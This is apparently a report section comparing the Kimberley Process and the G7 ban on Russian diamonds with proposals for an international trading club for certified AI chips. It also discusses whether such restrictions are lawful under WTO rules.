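The EU originally planned a stricter system. JCK reported that from 1 September 2024, a blockchain-based tracking system was supposed to certify the non-Russian origin of every rough or polished diamond over half a carat. In June 2024 the EU postponed this to 1 March 2025 to allow more time to set it up.

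In February 2025 the Council postponed the deadline again, to 1 January 2026. According to Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs*, it cited unresolved "governance issues" and the need to monitor the "level playing field" among G7 countries. If Antwerp demands a digital record for every stone while New York accepts a signed letter, dealers have a reason to avoid Antwerp.

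Two weeks before the new deadline, the Commission said that countries' evidence requirements were still not coherent enough and that the law needed to change. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) replaced the planned certificate for polished stones with a due-diligence statement, rather than postponing the rule a third time. The statement became legally mandatory on 24 April 2026, but the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), which represents the city's diamond trade, had told traders in its *Update on the G7 Sanctions* to attach one from 1 January.

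In the statement, the importer of a polished diamond of 0.5 carats or more declares that the stone was not mined or processed in Russia. The importer also confirms taking reasonable steps to check this and to keep traceable stones apart from those of unknown origin. JCK quoted an AWDC spokesperson calling this a higher standard than before, when importers only had to attest that they were not buying Russian stones.

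The evidence behind the statement can still be weak. Under the AWDC's *Quick step-by-step plan*, an importer asks the supplier where the diamonds were mined, and the supplier can answer with a KP certificate, a G7 or grandfather number, or just a declaration. The Commission recommends records from commercial tracing systems but also accepts other documents. An honest importer can therefore sign a false statement if the supplier lies.

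Belgian officials began verifying some of these papers on 4 May 2026 through random checks on polished diamond imports. They now carry out the checks before the goods clear customs, according to the AWDC's *UPDATE Spotchecks by the FPS Economy on imports of polished diamonds*, and can hold a shipment until the importer produces any missing documents.

As of December 2026, rough stones of 0.5 carats or more need a KP certificate that names the countries of mining and a G7 certificate from Antwerp, unless they qualify as old stock. Polished stones of that size need the due-diligence statement and supporting documents. The EU still plans to require digital tracing but has not set a date, according to Jeffay's *Stricter Rules to Outlaw Russian Diamonds* (2025).

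### The lighter American check

The United States has no equivalent of the Antwerp office. Under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Additional Guidance on Non-industrial Diamonds and Diamond Jewelry and Unsorted Diamonds*, importers upload a statement on their own letterhead certifying that the stones were not wholly or partly mined or processed in Russia. Importers who use the exemption for older stock instead certify that the stones were outside Russia by the cutoff date.

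In early 2025 American customs officials announced that, from April, importers would have to declare the country where their diamonds were mined. The notice did not specify whether they needed evidence, according to Rapaport's *US to Demand Origin Declaration for Diamonds*. Officials later said that the declared origin should be verifiable, but Rapaport's *Diamond Origin Declaration ‘Should Be Verifiable,’ US Govt. Says* reported that it was still unclear whether proof would be required. An update, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Planned Implementation of Additional Required Data Elements*, again described the new data fields as planned.

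The American system costs honest traders less, and prosecutors can use a false certification as evidence against the person who signed it, but they first have to discover that it is false. Americans buy more diamond jewellery than shoppers in any other country, so Europe's strict checks matter less than they would if the United States applied them too.

### Did the ban hurt Alrosa?

Revenue at Alrosa, Russia's leading diamond producer, fell by 33 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Рентабельность на грани* (2026). Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by more than 60 per cent, to their lowest half-year level since 2015. In November the company suspended mining at several sites after its first loss in six years.

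Newspapers disagree about the cause of Alrosa's difficulties. Rzeczpospolita's *Sankcje na rosyjskie diamenty zatrzymują im wydobycie. Koncern Alrosa notuje największe straty* (2026) blamed Western sanctions and said that Alrosa had stopped work at its largest deposits. The halted sites included those of a subsidiary that supplies 11 per cent of the group's diamonds. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Alrosa Halts Diamond Mining at Some Sites to Cut Costs* (2026) described the sites as among the company's least profitable. Kommersant attributed the fall in revenue and earnings to lower diamond prices and a stronger rouble, which hurts an exporter that earns foreign currency but pays its workers in roubles.

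The timing supports Kommersant. All the main bans on loose stones were in force by September 2024, so they applied throughout the first half of both 2025 and 2026. They can explain why Alrosa earned less in both periods than it would have in an open market, but not easily why there was a further fall of a third between the two.

Producers outside Russia were struggling too. Debswana, Botswana's main diamond company, sharply reduced its output in 2024 although it was not under sanctions. The average price of rough diamonds exported from the United Arab Emirates fell by about 10 per cent in 2025. Alrosa expected world production in 2026 to be 90 to 95 million carats, the lowest in about forty years, and one of its managers blamed exhausted deposits. Companies had also cut production to support prices, according to Kommersant's *Поставки в ограненном объеме* (2026), while analysts complained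 that De Beers was unsettling the market by selling more.

The ban may still have lowered the price Alrosa receives. When a seller loses some of its customers, the others can demand a discount. To measure any discount, researchers would need to compare Russian and non-Russian stones of the same size and quality, sold at the same time. National average prices would not isolate it, because countries mine different kinds of stones.

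### Where the trade went

The ban has not kept Russian diamonds off the world market. Russia's exports fell by only 2 per cent by weight in 2025, although its mines produced 15.5 per cent less than in 2024, so it evidently sold some of its stocks.

India and the UAE are the most likely destinations for Russian diamonds. India polishes most of the world's diamonds, and the UAE is the busiest trading centre by number of certificates. Neither has joined the ban, so both can lawfully accept a Russian parcel with a KP certificate. Because the KP publishes only national totals, outsiders cannot tell how many Russian stones each country bought or how much of that trade used to go through Antwerp.

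Antwerp has lost business. The value of EU rough exports fell by 26 per cent, or more than $1 billion, in 2025, according to RIA Novosti's *Стоимость экспорта алмазов странами ЕС снизилась на 26 процентов* (2026), which used KP figures. Emirati export prices fell in the same year, so a weak market probably explains part of the European decline. Some dealers may also have moved parcels elsewhere to avoid Europe's paperwork, especially after March 2025, when many mixed-origin certificates became useless for larger stones. The available totals don't show how much of the decline came from this and how much from ordinary competition between Antwerp and Dubai.

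The checks can cause problems even for dealers who stay, because a parcel can be delayed at the one office it must pass through, or stopped altogether if a document is missing. Certified stones can return without another origin check, but this saves time only on later trips.

### Objections from producers and cutters

African governments have accused the West of bypassing the KP. Their complaint about procedure is fair, because the G7 and the EU wrote rules for diamonds from Botswana and Angola without giving those countries a vote. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, replied in November 2024 that the ban followed Russia's continued refusal to let the KP address the war. It also said that criticism of the ban by the KP's chair at the time, Ahmed Bin Sulayem of the UAE, was unfounded, and promised to keep working for reform inside the KP.

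This explains why the EU acted outside the KP, but not why an African producer's exports should face extra checks because of a Russian war. The checks are more burdensome for stones that dealers have mixed along the way than for a parcel that comes straight from a mining country, because that parcel's KP certificate already names the country. The Commission says the new controls complement KP certification, and the EU does use KP certificates as part of its evidence.

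For Indian cutters, the difficulty is mostly practical. They can legally buy Russian rough diamonds in India, but they must keep the larger Russian stones separate if they want to sell other loose diamonds to Europe or the United States. To do so, they have to sort their stock by country of mining and keep records that foreign customers can check. They do not have to do this for stones under half a carat, and the exemptions cover stock they bought before the bans. IDEX Online noted that without the American extension, some traders might have had to sell stones in a hurry or write down their value, although the sanctions were not aimed at them.

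### A club of customers

The KP needed the large producers to join, whereas the G7 ban is an agreement among importing countries to refuse one producer's diamonds. Russia is not in the G7 and could not veto its members' import rules, so they were able to act within two years of the invasion of Ukraine.

The ban is weaker than removal from the KP because Russia can still sell rough diamonds to participants that have not joined the ban. It can still reduce Russia's income if those buyers pay less, even when the number of carats sold hardly changes.

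Enforcement also depends on people outside the club. An Indian manufacturer knows which stones came from Alrosa, while a customs officer in Antwerp or New York sees a polished diamond and some documents. European and American officials can punish their own importers, but they rely on Indian companies to keep honest records. Those companies have a reason to do so because they want to keep their Western customers, but they also have a reason to cheat if Russian rough is cheaper and inspectors seldom look.

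The G7 could copy the Kimberley Process's rule and refuse diamonds from any country that still buys rough diamonds from Russia. That would put much more pressure on Russia, but it would also cut Western jewellers off from India's workshops.

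## What would a trading club for certified AI chips look like?

The Kimberley Process (KP) and the G7 ban both rely mainly on members refusing to buy. A club for AI chips would rely mostly on members refusing to sell, because a few companies control the supply. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). A small group of supplying countries could therefore start a club without first persuading most of the world's buyers to join.

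No such club exists, although researchers have published several designs and the US government has tried out some of the parts. No prominent proposal seems to be modeled on the KP. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements for lessons for AI, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports, but not the diamond trade.

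### What to certify and what to withhold

Whether a rough diamond is a conflict diamond depends on its past, which is fixed once it leaves the mine, so a single check at the border could in principle settle the matter. The worry with a new AI chip is what its owner will do with it over the next few years, which a single border check can't settle.

A trading club could certify the chip itself, using built-in hardware that reports its location or counts its calculations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms of this general kind and found that the ones most needed to verify a treaty were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that circuits that count calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

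A government could instead approve firms. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a US rule that lets chip factories avoid a licence requirement if an approved chip designer or packaging company vouches for the chips. Inspectors could also certify data centres, where any misuse would take place, but companies would worry about their trade secrets.

The remaining option is to certify a state's whole system of regulation and leave the state to police its own firms. This option is closest to the KP, where a certificate is only as reliable as the controls of the government that issued it.

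KP participants review one another, whereas most designs for AI would create an international body to do the certifying. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes regional authorities under organisations such as the African Union, so that rich countries would not do all the checking.

Finally, the members have to decide what to withhold from outsiders, which could be chips, the machines that make them, rented compute or finished AI products. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three restrict exports of AI chips and only one limits outsiders' access to cloud computing. Without such a limit, an excluded company could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy.

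Some proposals would not restrict trade with non-members. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* suggests a registry, backed by the G7 but open to every country, that would record who owns and uses large groups of chips. Owners would report transfers to non-members but could still make them. The registry would serve a similar purpose to the KP's statistics, but it would not be a closed club, because a country would lose no trade by staying out.

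### A certificate for whole countries

The fullest design is the International AI Organization (IAIO), proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The IAIO would set minimum standards and certify states and their regulators ("jurisdictions") instead of individual companies or AI projects. To earn a certificate, a state would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them.

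One version of the standards would require each state to run three kinds of licence:

- for AI models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros)
- for the firms that train models with large amounts of compute
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips

A licensed data centre could not supply compute to an unlicensed firm or project. It would have to account for every high-end chip it bought and report customers who were training the most advanced models. A small state that could not afford its own inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but the state would still impose any penalties.

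Two trade restrictions would make the certificate valuable. Members would stop exporting chips and other important inputs to uncertified states, and stop importing products whose supply chains included AI from those states. The export ban resembles current American chip controls. The import ban is closer to the KP, since outsiders would lose their customers.

The import ban would be very hard to apply. If engineers in a certified country designed a car with help from a model trained in an uncertified country, the car would break the rule, but a customs officer could not tell by looking at it. The KP avoids a similar problem by ending its control when a diamond is polished. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development.

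### Making enforcement a condition of membership

International agreements often fail because, when one state breaks the rules, each of the others would rather keep trading with it and let somebody else impose sanctions. The IAIO proposal includes an optional measure to avoid this. After a period of notice, a state would have to write both trade restrictions into its own law to be certified.

If the IAIO then withdrew a country's certificate, the other members' laws would already forbid trading chips with it. A government that wanted to keep selling chips there would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would therefore be the default, whereas it normally takes effort from governments.

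The KP already works this way, since its participants must refuse to trade with non-participants. The rule has a weakness, though, because somebody still has to decide to exclude a country. In 2009 KP participants acknowledged credible signs of serious faults in Zimbabwe but could not agree to suspend it, so their laws against trading with outsiders never applied to it.

Trager and colleagues leave open who would control the IAIO. They suggest that its board might reserve influence for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for advanced nuclear states. Those states might not join otherwise, but they would also be the hardest to exclude. They also acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others could follow.

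### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The IAIO's design draws on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the same standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports may turn away or detain ships from countries that fail to comply.

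The third model, the Financial Action Task Force, sets standards against money laundering and puts countries with weak controls on public lists. It checks both whether a country has the right laws and whether it achieves 11 practical outcomes. The KP admitted its first 40 members in 2003 based on their paperwork, so the Task Force is a better guide to assessing members.

These models suit the IAIO because states generally want their own planes and banks to be safe. Agreement would be harder for AI, where the leading states are rivals and may suspect each other of using inspections to steal technology. The proposal therefore lets home governments inspect their own advanced firms. That protects secrets, but the IAIO would then depend on each government's honesty, as the KP does.

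The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The KP has a similar gap, since its definition of conflict diamonds excludes violence by a government's own soldiers. The military exemption may make the club easier for governments to join, but a state could escape the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

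### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses nuclear controls as the model instead. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits what nuclear material and equipment can be exported to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield proposes a new agency to set and monitor safeguards for advanced AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would not export large quantities of the best chips to states that failed to meet those safeguards.

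The agreement would develop in four phases. Companies would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every transfer to a registry. The registry could begin with reports from only six firms, including Nvidia and TSMC. In the second phase, members would record who was responsible for each chip at every stage and carry out random audits. In the third, new chips would contain security hardware. Only in the last phase would members withhold chips from countries outside the system.

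Belfield's agency would monitor firms and data centres, and might inspect them itself, whereas the IAIO would mainly assess governments. Belfield describes this as a difference of degree. Belfield's trade rule is simpler because it restricts only exports of data-centre chips, which make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. Customs officers would not have to work out which imported goods were made with the help of AI.

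Exclusion could hurt a country quickly, because AI chips go out of date within a few years and a country that cannot buy new ones falls behind. Diamonds do not age this way, so an excluded mining country can store its stones and sell them when it returns. Belfield expects members to defend the rule out of self-interest too, since they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that attracted AI companies with weaker regulation.

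Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would give people more reason to smuggle chips, develop AI that needs fewer of them, or build rival factories. Like the NPT, it could look like some countries deciding what others may have. Gulf states that buy many chips but have little AI regulation might resent it, and it could increase tension with China. Belfield replies that American controls already have most of these drawbacks, and that the agreement would at least give an excluded country a way in.

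### A club to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, has proposed a stricter design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban members from training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

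Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about four years to complete a training run large enough for the treaty to ban, but only about two weeks to complete one large enough to require approval. The limit would therefore make banned training impractically slow, but someone could still secretly do smaller runs that required approval.

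*Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the trade rules for a related draft treaty. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but not to anyone outside. Sales of chip-making machines would face stricter control even inside the club, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, although members could ban this too.

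The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would at first put a council of two states, the United States and China, in charge. Two governments can agree more easily than 60, but either could veto any new measure. Taiwan could take part through a special arrangement, as it does with nuclear inspections. The KP provided for Taiwan in a footnote, but Taiwan trades very few diamonds. A chip club would depend on Taiwan for most of its chips, although neither the United States nor China formally recognises Taiwan as a state.

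Looser schemes would coordinate national export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one option in which members would share a list of countries that could not receive AI chips without what amounts to an international licence. It also warns that such an agreement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds a global registry of chip production and sales, which governments could use to deny licences to exporters with suspicious records.

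Shared lists can also be hard to update. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate exports of arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the arrangement's lists, much as it has blocked discussion of Ukraine in the KP.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest a government has come to a worldwide system of this kind. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes how the rule sorted countries into three tiers for AI chip licensing. The United States and 18 close partners were in the top tier and could obtain chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy. The bottom tier included China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, and the rule largely denied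 them advanced chips.

The rule had insiders and outsiders, but it was not a club in the KP's sense. The US government wrote it alone and put countries into tiers without a common test that any of them could try to pass. The duties fell on companies that exported or used the chips. Governments in the top tier did not have to promise one another to refuse to trade with the bottom tier.

The rule was also easy to undo because only one government had made it. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before it took effect, and the Commerce Department said it would have "stifled American innovation", according to Briefly's *Washington reportedly moves to put AI chips on tighter leash*.

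In early 2026 the same department drafted another worldwide system. It would have extended licensing from about 40 countries to almost every country, according to Capacity's *Washington AI Nvidia chip rules could threaten digital sovereignty*. Shilov's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* reported that small purchases would have had a quick review, while large data centres would have faced a much harder one. The department withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to Fudan University, and on 16 March launched a programme to promote American AI exports.

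American policy has also allowed some sales to China partly in return for money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how Nvidia's H200 chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the government could charge a 25 per cent tariff. A closed club would instead make access depend on the buyer's controls.

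According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop buyers from diverting American chips, especially to China. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* argues that allies could copy the act's tracking rules and build a system of "trusted trade". That would bring the United States closer to a trading club, but only if the allies passed similar laws.

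### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of governments, but its rules are much weaker. The United States launched it in Washington in December 2025 with a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data networks. The early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and India joined in February 2026.

The Pax Silica declaration's principles are not legally binding, according to AI CERTs. The US State Department calls the group a partnership, not an exclusionary bloc. Members do not certify one another's regulation or promise to stop selling chips to outsiders. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that the group needs ways to bring in new members to have an impact.

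The KP's core document is not a treaty either, but participants put its rules into national law and can lose their place if they ignore them. Pax Silica includes some of the governments that a chip club would need, but it does not currently place similar obligations on them. It could become such a club if its members adopted those obligations.

### The two designs side by side

The table sets the main parts of the KP beside their nearest counterparts for chips.

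| Part of the KP | Nearest counterpart for chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Covers rough diamonds only | Chips above a set level of performance | Exists in US export controls |
| Agreed definition of a conflict diamond | None | No counterpart |
| Government certificate for each shipment | Export licence, or a registry entry for each chip | Licences exist; a global registry is only proposed |
| Minimum requirements for joining | IAIO certification of a state's regulation | Proposed |
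| Ban on trade with non-participants | Ban on chip exports to uncertified states | Proposed; existing bans are national |
| Shared statistics on production and trade | Global registry of chips and their owners | Proposed |
| Review visits by other participants | Audits of states, or inspections of data centres | Proposed |
| Plenary that decides by consensus | IAIO board, or a US-Chinese council with vetoes | Proposed |
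| Removal and readmission | Loss and recovery of certification | Proposed |
| Control ends when a stone is polished | None, because a chip can be misused throughout its working life | No counterpart |

The most important thing a chip club lacks is an agreement among governments about which uses of AI chips to forbid. KP participants agreed at the start that they were trying to stop rebels from selling diamonds, so they could design certificates and controls for that purpose. The American chip controls mainly restrict who may have the chips and do not define what a trusted buyer must not do with them.

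The usual substitute is the amount of computing used to train a model, but the limits differ in size and purpose. The IAIO proposal would require a licence for training at 10²⁴ calculations, while the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training at that level. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times that much computing. EU law imposes extra duties above 10²⁵, and an American order that President Trump revoked in 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶.

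Any fixed number would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as much computing each year to train an equally capable model. If that continued for five years, a developer could stay under the same limit and build a model that would have needed over 200 times as much computing at the start. Their treaty would let its technical director change the limits for 30 days in an emergency, after which both the United States and China would have to approve the change. KP participants have not managed to change their definition since 2003, while a chip club might have to revise its own every year or two.

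## Is it lawful to refuse trade with outsiders?

A closed trading club breaks the main rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) unless an exception or a waiver covers it. The Kimberley Process (KP) has had a waiver since 2003. A chip club would probably have to rely on the exceptions, because a waiver needs very wide support and excluded countries could vote against it. Challenging the club would also be difficult, because the WTO's appeals body has no members, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

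### The three rules

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods among WTO members. Under Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, a member that gives an advantage to one country's goods must give the same advantage to similar goods from every other member. Article XI forbids members to ban or limit imports or exports, though they may charge duties and taxes. Under Article XIII, a member that does restrict trade in a product must apply the restriction to all other members alike.

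Suppose a peaceful country belongs to the WTO but not to the KP, and one of its dealers sends a parcel of rough diamonds to Antwerp. Customs officers turn the parcel away because it has no KP certificate. This refusal is an import ban under Article XI. They would have let in similar stones from Botswana, so the ban also conflicts with Articles I and XIII. The EU's refusal to export rough diamonds to that country raises the same problems.

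The KP's founders held a workshop on the conflict in February 2002, and the core document requires the scheme to be consistent with international trade law. They worried much less about the ban on trading uncertified stones between participants, because the governments on both sides of the trade had agreed to it.

### Morals, health and security

Article XX of the GATT allows measures necessary to protect public morals or human life and health, among other aims. But a government must not use them to discriminate unjustifiably between countries in the same situation, or as a disguised way to restrict trade.

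Feichtner (2008) thought in *The Waiver Power of the WTO* that public morals offered the best defence of the Kimberley Process. Europeans may believe it is wrong to buy diamonds that help pay for a war, and certificates help keep those diamonds out of European shops. The argument about protecting human life is weaker because the EU would have to justify a trade ban by its effect on people in other countries.

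A total ban on outsiders is hard to defend even on moral grounds, because a peaceful non-participant cannot use its own certificate to show that its stones are clean. Feichtner thought a WTO panel might find this unjustifiable, especially since the ban's main purpose was to make countries join, an aim Article XX does not recognise. The KP's acceptance of Taiwan's certificates weakens the objection a little.

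Article XXI, on security, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or takes place during a war or "other emergency in international relations". It also lets a member carry out its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security.

The second part covered the embargoes on Angolan and Sierra Leonean diamonds, because the UN Security Council had ordered every state to apply them. In resolution 1459, adopted in January 2003, the Council "strongly supported" the KP, as a later UN document noted, but it did not order any state to join or to stop trading with outsiders.

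### The waiver of May 2003

Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked the WTO for a waiver on 11 November 2002, six days after the announcement at Interlaken. Rediff's *WTO waiver for Kimberly norm on diamond trade* (2003) listed 11 applicants by the following February, adding Australia, Brazil, Israel, South Korea, the Philippines, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and the United States to the original three. The WTO's committee on trade in goods backed the request on 26 February. In *WTO Approves Kimberley Waiver*, Even Zohar (2003) marvelled at the "unprecedented speed" with which the WTO had agreed to violate its own free-trade principles. The General Council, where all WTO members sit, granted the waiver on 15 May and backdated it to 1 January.

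The waiver suspends the first paragraphs of Articles I, XI and XIII for measures that are necessary to ban trade in rough diamonds with non-participants and consistent with the scheme. It does not cover restrictions on trade between participants, which the applicants had not asked it to cover. It protects the members that requested it and any others that notify the WTO that they want to be covered. The EU and Switzerland opted in even though they thought their bans were already lawful.

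In the preamble, members explained that they were granting the waiver "for reasons of legal certainty" and were not judging whether the KP's rules already complied with WTO law.

A country that loses trade can still ask for consultations and then take the matter to the General Council, which can make recommendations. The country can also start a formal dispute, but it cannot base its case on the suspended rules if the ban stays within the waiver's terms.

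In the United States, the waiver has practical importance beyond legal certainty because the Clean Diamond Trade Act relies on it. President George W. Bush certified on 29 July 2003 that the waiver was in effect, in a letter published as the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003).

### Extensions to 2030

WTO waivers must have an end date, so participants have had to keep asking for more time.

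| General Council decision | Waiver runs until |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2003 | 31 December 2006 |
| 15 December 2006 | 31 December 2012 |
| December 2012 | 31 December 2018 |
| 26 July 2018 | 31 December 2024 |
| 16 December 2024 | 31 December 2030 |

In December 2024, the General Council extended the waiver for six years, 15 days before it was due to expire, according to the WTO's *Annual Report*. The decision lists 21 members, counting the EU as one, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The 2018 extension listed 28, according to the WTO's *Waivers* (2019). China is a KP participant but appears on neither list. Unless it opted in separately, its ban on trade with non-participants depends on the GATT exceptions or on no other WTO member bringing a complaint.

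### Did the scheme need a waiver?

Most lawyers who wrote about the question, including Price (2003) in *The Kimberley Process*, thought the GATT exceptions already allowed the KP's restrictions. Joost Pauwelyn, a trade lawyer, also criticised the waiver because he thought asking the WTO's permission implied that trade law ranks above agreements on peace and human rights.

Pauwelyn argued that both parts of the security exception could apply, because the UN had endorsed the scheme and some people had linked diamonds to terrorism. He also thought governments that adopted the scheme had accepted its restrictions among themselves. He would have preferred WTO members to issue an official interpretation of the GATT stating that measures needed to carry out the KP would be presumed to fall under the security exception.

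Feichtner disputed much of this. An endorsement is not an obligation under the UN Charter. Since the exception allows "any action" to meet such an obligation, defining "obligation" loosely would excuse almost anything. The KP's documents do not mention terrorism as a reason for the scheme. The core document also isn't binding, so it is hard to argue that governments gave up legal rights by adopting it. Feichtner's argument about the UN Charter is the stronger one, because Article XXI refers to obligations and the Security Council had imposed none.

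Feichtner defended waivers for two other reasons. A waiver prevents a lawsuit that a government would otherwise have to win, which matters to poor countries that cannot afford a long case. It also leaves the decision to governments, which can debate whether the scheme is fair and effective, while judges on a trade panel can only interpret WTO law and may know little about wars over diamonds.

Governments discussed the first waiver request, and 30 delegations attended a consultation in January 2003. The latest extension looks more routine. The General Council dealt with it alongside five waivers on tariff classifications, and the Government of Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists the diamond request without comment, although Canada was one of the first three applicants. Members could have debated the Central African Republic, since the KP had just lifted its restrictions on the country.

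Practice since 2003 partly supports Pauwelyn's worry about the signal the waiver sends. The waiver's preamble leaves open whether the KP needs a waiver. But the EU, which once thought the KP did not need one, now cites the waiver in a WTO notification to justify its diamond restrictions. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a club of this kind needs the WTO's permission.

### Would a ban on chip exports be necessary?

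AI chips are goods, so a ban on exporting them to uncertified states would break the same three rules. Rented compute is a service and falls under a separate agreement with its own duty of equal treatment and similar exceptions.

Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation to certify states' AI regulation, and argue that exceptions in WTO rules would probably cover its trade restrictions. To qualify under the exceptions for life and health, the restrictions would have to pass a four-factor necessity test.

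The importance of the aim is the easiest factor to satisfy. Trager and colleagues assume that protecting people from dangerous AI would be important enough, and a panel would probably agree. A chip club has an advantage over the KP here, because an AI system trained abroad could harm people in the country that exported the chips. But a government must show that safety is its real aim, and a panel might ask why the United States accepted some chip sales to China once it could charge a tariff on them.

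The club must also show that its ban contributes to that aim. Trager and colleagues say this would depend on how the restrictions were designed, and expect them to pass if they reduce the risks effectively. A club that also controlled cloud computing and policed smuggling would therefore have a stronger case than one that only banned exports.

Refusing to sell is the most restrictive trade measure possible, which counts against the club. Trager and colleagues reply that protecting lives is important enough to weigh heavily in favour of a strict measure. That seems right for a threat that could kill many people, but less so for their broader list of harms, which includes biased algorithms. A panel would be more likely to accept a ban limited to large quantities of the most advanced chips than one that also covered chips for ordinary office software.

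A panel would also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available, and this fourth factor is the hardest for a club that certifies whole countries. Suppose a hospital company in an uncertified state offers to put its chips in an inspected data centre and let foreign auditors check how it uses them. Refusing to sell to it because its country has no AI regulator looks like the KP's refusal of clean diamonds from outsiders, which Feichtner thought was the hardest part of the scheme to defend.

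The club could reply that inspecting individual buyers doesn't work well enough yet. Ansari finds that the hardware most needed for verification is also the least developed, which would support this reply. The argument would weaken as the technology improved, because banning sales to a whole country would be harder to justify if chips could reliably report their location and use.

Trager and colleagues expect a panel to be more sympathetic if the restrictions follow internationally agreed standards. They cite the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which favours such standards. But that agreement defines an international body as one open to at least all WTO members, so rules written by a few chip-producing countries might not qualify. The club would also have to apply its test fairly. If it certified an ally with weak controls and rejected a rival with better ones, its ban could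 fail under Article XX even if the ban was necessary.

### Who decides what counts as a security threat?

The security exception is attractive to governments because it has no necessity test of this kind. For decades some governments, including the United States, argued that no panel could question a member's claim to be protecting its security.

After conflict broke out between Russia and Ukraine in 2014, Russia restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods by road and rail across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained to the WTO, and Russia replied that the WTO panel had no power to examine its security measures. The panel rejected that argument in April 2019.

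The panel decided it could check whether a war or other emergency in international relations existed when Russia acted. It defined such an emergency broadly, to include armed conflict, the threat of it, and heightened tension or crisis. Political or economic disagreement was not enough unless it also involved military interests or public order.

Under the ruling, a government may mostly decide for itself what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and explain them clearly enough. Its measures must also have a plausible connection to those interests, which is much easier to show than that the measures are necessary. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly reached a crisis and the transit restrictions were not an implausible response.

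In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they did not find an emergency in international relations.

A ban on selling advanced chips to a military rival has a better chance of qualifying for the security exception than those tariffs did. The exporting government could point to tension over Taiwan, or use the separate provision for goods that supply a military establishment. The argument would work less well for a club that refused to sell to any uncertified state, because a poor country without AI inspectors isn't necessarily involved in an emergency with anyone. A club with universal rules would therefore fit better under Article XX.

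### China's complaint

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. China began a WTO dispute on 12 December that year, arguing that the controls broke several trade rules, including those on equal treatment and export restrictions. The United States replied that its national security was not a matter for WTO judges.

A dispute begins with consultation between the two governments. If the talks fail, the complainant can normally ask for a panel after 60 days, but China's complaint has not led to a ruling on the chip controls.

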